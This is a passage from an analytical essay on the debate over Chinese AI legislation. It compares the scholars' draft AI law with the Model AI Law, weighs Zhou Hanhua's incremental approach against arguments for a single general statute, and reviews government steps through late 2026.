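The rival scholars' draft of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), would create no new office. Existing departments would regulate AI in their own fields, and a national mechanism would coordinate them. Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying and Han Xuzhi are among the seven drafters, so their essays in the Beihang journal partly defend their own bill. The bill's approach is easier to adopt because no ministry loses power, but China's experience with privacy suggests that coordination alone will not end the overlap. The bill gives its regulators clearer powers of investigation than version 1.0 gives the National AI Office. The bill's regulators could question people, copy contracts and accounts, inspect premises and, with approval, seize equipment.

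The CUPL draft has a category of "critical AI" instead of a negative list. It covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a level of computing power, size and use to be set later. Critical AI would not need a permit unless another law required one. Its provider would have to register within seven working days of learning that the authorities had classified it as critical. Developers and providers would need a safety department, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and an annual risk assessment.

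The Hangzhou software would almost certainly be critical AI, since a wrong ranking can lead to a death. The company could start work without waiting for approval, but it would have to check the risks more often than every two years, the audit interval in version 1.0.

Patients would be better off under the CUPL draft. It has a chapter on individual rights, and Zhang and colleagues give anyone whose interests an AI may significantly affect the right to an explanation, even if they don't operate it. They could also reject a decision made by AI alone and ask for a new one with human involvement. Employers could not dismiss or punish workers solely because of an AI's decision. Another chapter has rules for nine areas, including courts, news, self-driving cars and social credit. In medicine, AI could only serve as a reference, so a nurse would have to make the final decision on the ranking.

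The family would also have a simpler lawsuit, because it would not first have to show that the provider broke a duty. A provider of critical AI must pay for harm unless it proves that it was not at fault. If the hospital was at fault in using the software, it would be liable too. The highest fine is 5% of revenue instead of 4%, and the fines also apply to users.

The CUPL draft is weaker on foundation models. Companies that build on a model are generally responsible for what they make. The model's provider shares liability if it knew, or should have known, that they were using the model illegally and did nothing. The two sides must sign a contract on how to handle risks and liability, so a powerful model company could push the costs onto its customers. The bill also lacks a clear chain of warnings like the one in Article 34. The developer of a critical model must disclose risks to its users,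 but whether the Chengdu company counts as a user is open to interpretation.

Research and free open-source AI would be entirely exempt. Han defended the open-source exemption by arguing that developers who release open models cannot effectively control what others do with them. This is a good reason not to hold developers liable for every misuse, but it does little to justify excusing them from testing a model before release, when they still control it. Under this exemption, a company could train a model far above the threshold for critical AI, give it away, and have no duties under the law. The conditional relief in version 2.0 of the Model AI Law is better, provided that the conditions include safety tests.

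## Zhou Hanhua's case for small steps, and the course China has taken

The Model AI Law and the CUPL draft both assume that China should have one general AI law. In *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Legislation in China* (论我国人工智能立法的定位), Zhou Hanhua (2024) first asked what lawmakers take AI to be.

Zhou Hanhua observes that China already treats AI in two ways. Some rules treat it as a source of information content, to be managed much like news sites and social media. Other policies treat it as a technology and an industry to be developed. He thinks the content approach inevitably produces mismatched rules, and he explains why in Marxist terms. AI belongs to the "new productive forces", an official slogan for advanced technology since 2023. Content management belongs to the superstructure, the part of society made up of politics, law and ideas. Regulating AI as content therefore puts a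 productive force under controls meant for ideology. This framing is shrewd because officials who have adopted the slogan cannot easily dismiss an argument built on it.

His remedy is to treat AI as frontier technology, settle the basic principles of safety and development, and then work through the different branches of law. Legislators would enact, amend, repeal and interpret rules as each branch required. Repeal matters as much as enactment because Zhou Hanhua wants China to clear away rules and official practices that hold AI back. He also warns that one-size-fits-all legislation could do damage that is hard to undo. The Chinese phrase for his method, 小步快跑, means running fast in small steps. The article's English abstract mentions only the small steps, which makes the proposal sound slower than it is.

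Zhou Hanhua also calls AI law "asymmetric" (非对称性). The abstract does not define the word, but it presents the shift from content to technology as a way to reflect this asymmetry. He probably means that the law should favour development, so that each new restriction needs its own justification. The word might also refer to AI's uneven effects on the law, since driverless cars, for example, raise hard questions for traffic law but hardly any for inheritance law. Either reading supports reforming the law one branch at a time.

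The weak point is the claim about damage that is hard to undo. Chinese statutes do change slowly. The Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and legislators first amended it in 2025. A company that closed in the meantime would not have come back. But some harm from AI is also permanent. A developer who releases an open model cannot recall the copies, and no later amendment helps a patient who has died. Waiting is safer only where lawmakers can still correct the mistake afterwards. That probably covers most uses of AI, but not some of the most dangerous ones.

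### Testing the argument on the Interim Measures

The Interim Measures are a good test because the internet regulator wrote them mainly as content rules. It published a draft on 11 April 2023 and issued the final text with six other departments in July. Webster and Zhou call the revision significant, and almost every change made the rules lighter:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
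| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | The same public services, with an express exemption for companies and laboratories that do not serve the public |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
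| Users | Must give their real identity | Must have a service agreement with the provider |
| Unlawful output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must stop it, correct the problem and report it, with no fixed period for retraining |
| Safety assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
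| Fines | Up to 100,000 RMB where no other law sets a penalty | None beyond those in existing laws |

The April draft contained the kind of mismatch that Zhou Hanhua describes. It required providers to guarantee that their models' output was accurate. Such a duty makes some sense for a newspaper, which can check a story before printing it, but a language model composes a new answer to each question, and its provider cannot check every answer in advance. The final text required providers only to make an effort to ensure accuracy. It also called for regulators to be tolerant and prudent, and added provisions to encourage innovation.

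The core of the rules still follows the content approach. Providers are responsible as "producers" of online content, and the output must uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published the details of the safety assessment. It lists 31 risks, and 29 of them are kinds of objectionable or unlawful content, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy or copyright. Only the last two concern wrong or useless answers, and they apply to services with special safety needs, such as medical information. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and test its model on a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

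These tests suit a public chatbot fairly well. It is a productive force, but it also talks to millions of people, and any government that controls the press will want to control it too. The rules fit risk less well. The Interim Measures would not apply to the Hangzhou company that sells ranking software to a hospital, because it does not serve the public, although its mistakes could kill people, whereas a chatbot that writes poems could need a safety assessment. Zhou Hanhua could cite this as proof that content is the wrong starting point, and Zhou Hui could cite it as proof that the existing rules do not reach far enough.

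How regulators have applied the measures is a bigger problem for the small-steps approach. The measures only require a provider to carry out an assessment and file its algorithm, but in practice companies waited for approval. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, once the regulator had cleared it. A modest departmental rule produced something close to a licence, without the deadlines and written reasons that version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would require for its permits. Small legislative steps therefore do not guarantee light regulation. Zhou Hanhua seems aware of this, since he wants to abolish harmful practices as well as harmful rules, but unwritten practices are harder to abolish.

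The industry has nevertheless grown quickly under these rules. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's main economic planning body, said that users around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times, as Han Zhongnan (韩忠楠, 2026) reported for *Securities Times* in *发改委* ("NDRC"). This growth supports Zhou Hanhua's case against hurrying into a general law, but it also suggests that the content rules have hurt the industry less than his argument implies.

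The quick revision of the April draft is weaker evidence for small steps than it looks. The regulator softened the text before adopting it, after three months of comments and redrafting. The legislature also publishes bills for comment and usually reads them three times, so it could have softened a bad clause in an AI bill before passing it. The advantage of a departmental rule is that, after adoption, the regulator can amend it without waiting for a place on the legislature's agenda.

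### The case for one law

Zhou Hui's main argument is that China's existing AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy. In the Beihang essays, he listed the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and ethics review, along with a Shenzhen regulation to promote the AI industry, and concluded that they are also limited in scope and in the tools they give regulators.

Those tools are strictly limited. In China, departmental rules such as the Interim Measures rank below State Council regulations, which rank below statutes passed by the legislature. A department cannot create a new type of permit. Where no statute or State Council regulation sets a penalty, it can generally impose fines of no more than 100,000 RMB, the maximum in the April draft. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law would allow fines of up to 50 million RMB. Departmental rules, which China has used for most of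 its AI regulation, therefore cannot establish a negative list with real permits. Zhou Hanhua could reply that legislators can amend existing statutes to give regulators stronger powers. This works well for hospitals or cars, where a statute and an agency already exist, but less well for a flawed foundation model used across many industries.

Wang Yi (2026), also of the CASS Institute of Law, argues instead for a dedicated AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on trust as the purpose of AI legislation. Wang Yi thinks the debate has stalled because scholars keep trading off efficiency, safety and innovation, when all three depend on trust. Without trust, companies spend heavily on walling off their data, users hesitate to adopt new products, and regulators fall back on strict advance approval. A dedicated law would set a stable minimum for algorithms, data, responsibility and supervision,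 and leave the rest to developers. Wang Yi argues that lawmaking step by step or sector by sector leads to overlapping rules and conflicting definitions.

The complaint about definitions is sound. The Interim Measures treat developers and providers as one group, while the Model AI Law separates them, and a company needs to know which scheme applies. The argument about trust is less convincing, because Wang Yi offers no evidence that a general law would create trust. The public relations firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and neither country had a general AI statute. People may trust systems that do not deserve it, which would be a reason to regulate, but a different one from Wang Yi's.

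Wang Yi also concedes a point that helps the other side, which is that nobody can yet tell which AI problems need a law and which will disappear as the technology develops. If so, legislators who write a general law now will have to guess. Wang Yi therefore proposes legislating only minimum rules that will hold however the technology develops, such as bans on algorithmic discrimination and the misuse of data. Such rules would last, but they would leave most of the difficult decisions to regulators.

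The advocates of a single AI law also disagree about what to put in it. Wang Yi would sort AI into high, medium and low risk, the kind of grading that Zhou Hui's negative list is meant to avoid. The CUPL drafters prefer a category of critical AI. These experts have studied the question for years and still disagree, which is a fairly good argument for not choosing yet.

Other scholars have defended waiting. Mei Xiaying (2025) of the University of International Business and Economics argues in *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* that the time is not fully ripe for a unified law, partly because such a law ought to offer something new and systematic. Yao Xu uses Zhou Hanhua's slogan of small, fast steps in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), published in Southern People Weekly. *中国人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China"), a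 June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises calls for early, strict and all-round regulation because they ignore how much AI systems differ in ability and use.

Zhi Zhenfeng, another researcher at the CASS Institute of Law, takes a position between those of his colleagues. In Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview for *Legal Daily*, he says that China should regulate by sector first and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Lawmakers would first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the current rules work. He argues that sectoral rules can be precise, while a general law meant to cover everything may end up as a set of empty principles. In the meantime, lawmakers can learn from court cases and local laws. But he also wants to raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal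 rank at a suitable time, which is close to Zhou Hui's point.

### Where the two sides agree

Zhou Hanhua and Zhou Hui differ on whether AI should be governed by many laws or one, but both want the law to promote AI as well as control it, and to remove obstacles to its development. Zhou Hui also worries about heavy compliance costs and would leave unsettled questions for later rules. Although the Model AI Law is a large law, version 2.0 includes some small steps. It proposes AI special zones, which are cities with more freedom to govern AI in their own way, and would relax some personal information duties for developers of foundation models.

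No one in this debate defends one-size-fits-all rules. Zhang Linghan and Cheng Ying, who helped write the CUPL draft, criticise them in the Beihang essays, as does Wang Yi. Zhou Hanhua's warning against them is therefore an argument against a general law only if such a law must treat different kinds of AI alike. The drafters can fairly reply that the negative list exists to avoid this, although the list is still blank.

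A possible compromise is a short general law, which Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law recommends in the same essays. It would set common principles and responsibilities, deliberately leave gaps on matters such as property rights in data, and defer to special laws on driverless cars or medical AI. Zhou Hanhua might accept such a law, since he also wants legislators to settle the basic principles first and does not rule out new laws. But version 1.0 goes well beyond this by including permits and a new regulator.

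### What the government has done

The State Council listed a draft AI Law in its 2023 legislative plan, among the bills it was preparing to submit to the legislature, and listed it again in 2024. Zheng Zhifeng took the 2023 listing to mean that a unified law was about to appear.

The AI bill did not appear, and in 2025 the State Council dropped it from its plan, referring instead to legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan for that year used the same looser language. Zhou Guangquan, a criminal law scholar who sits on the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, said in 2025 that a comprehensive law was not urgent. For now, the government was following something close to Zhou Hanhua's advice, although nothing shows that his article was the reason.

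In October 2025 legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026. Under this article, the state supports research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens safety supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng calls it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. That description is generous, since the article gives companies no specific duties. This small step was too little to change what the Hangzhou company has to do.

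In August 2026, legislators reviewed a more substantial example, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). This is Zhou Hanhua's method at its best, because the rules for driverless cars would be in the same law as the rules for drivers. Local governments are also experimenting, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), in the magazine *Outlook* (瞭望), describes local AI laws as scouting the way for later safety rules.

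By then, however, the government had returned to the idea of a general law. He Rong, the justice minister, said in March 2026 that China would speed up research on AI legislation. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to accelerate "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. Under the legislature's plan, published the same day, the departments concerned are to press ahead with research and drafting, with a review "as appropriate". Zhi Zhenfeng notes that AI is among the plan's preparatory projects. The legislature has therefore not committed itself to reading a bill in 2026.

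The NDRC has since become more definite. On 31 July its spokesman said it would speed up the legislative process for an "AI law", the name that had disappeared from the State Council's plan the year before. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang also promised laws on data, computing power and algorithms, rules for important uses of AI, and safety standards for its whole life cycle. The government thus plans to pursue a general law and sectoral laws at the same time. It has so far followed Zhou Hanhua's approach on timing, but he has not persuaded officials to give up on a general law.

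As of early December 2026, China has no national AI statute, and the government has not published a draft. It has not said how far the drafting has gone or whether the bill would include permits or a new regulator. Scholars are still proposing their own drafts, most recently a group at Zhejiang University in October. On 6 November the legislature's Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
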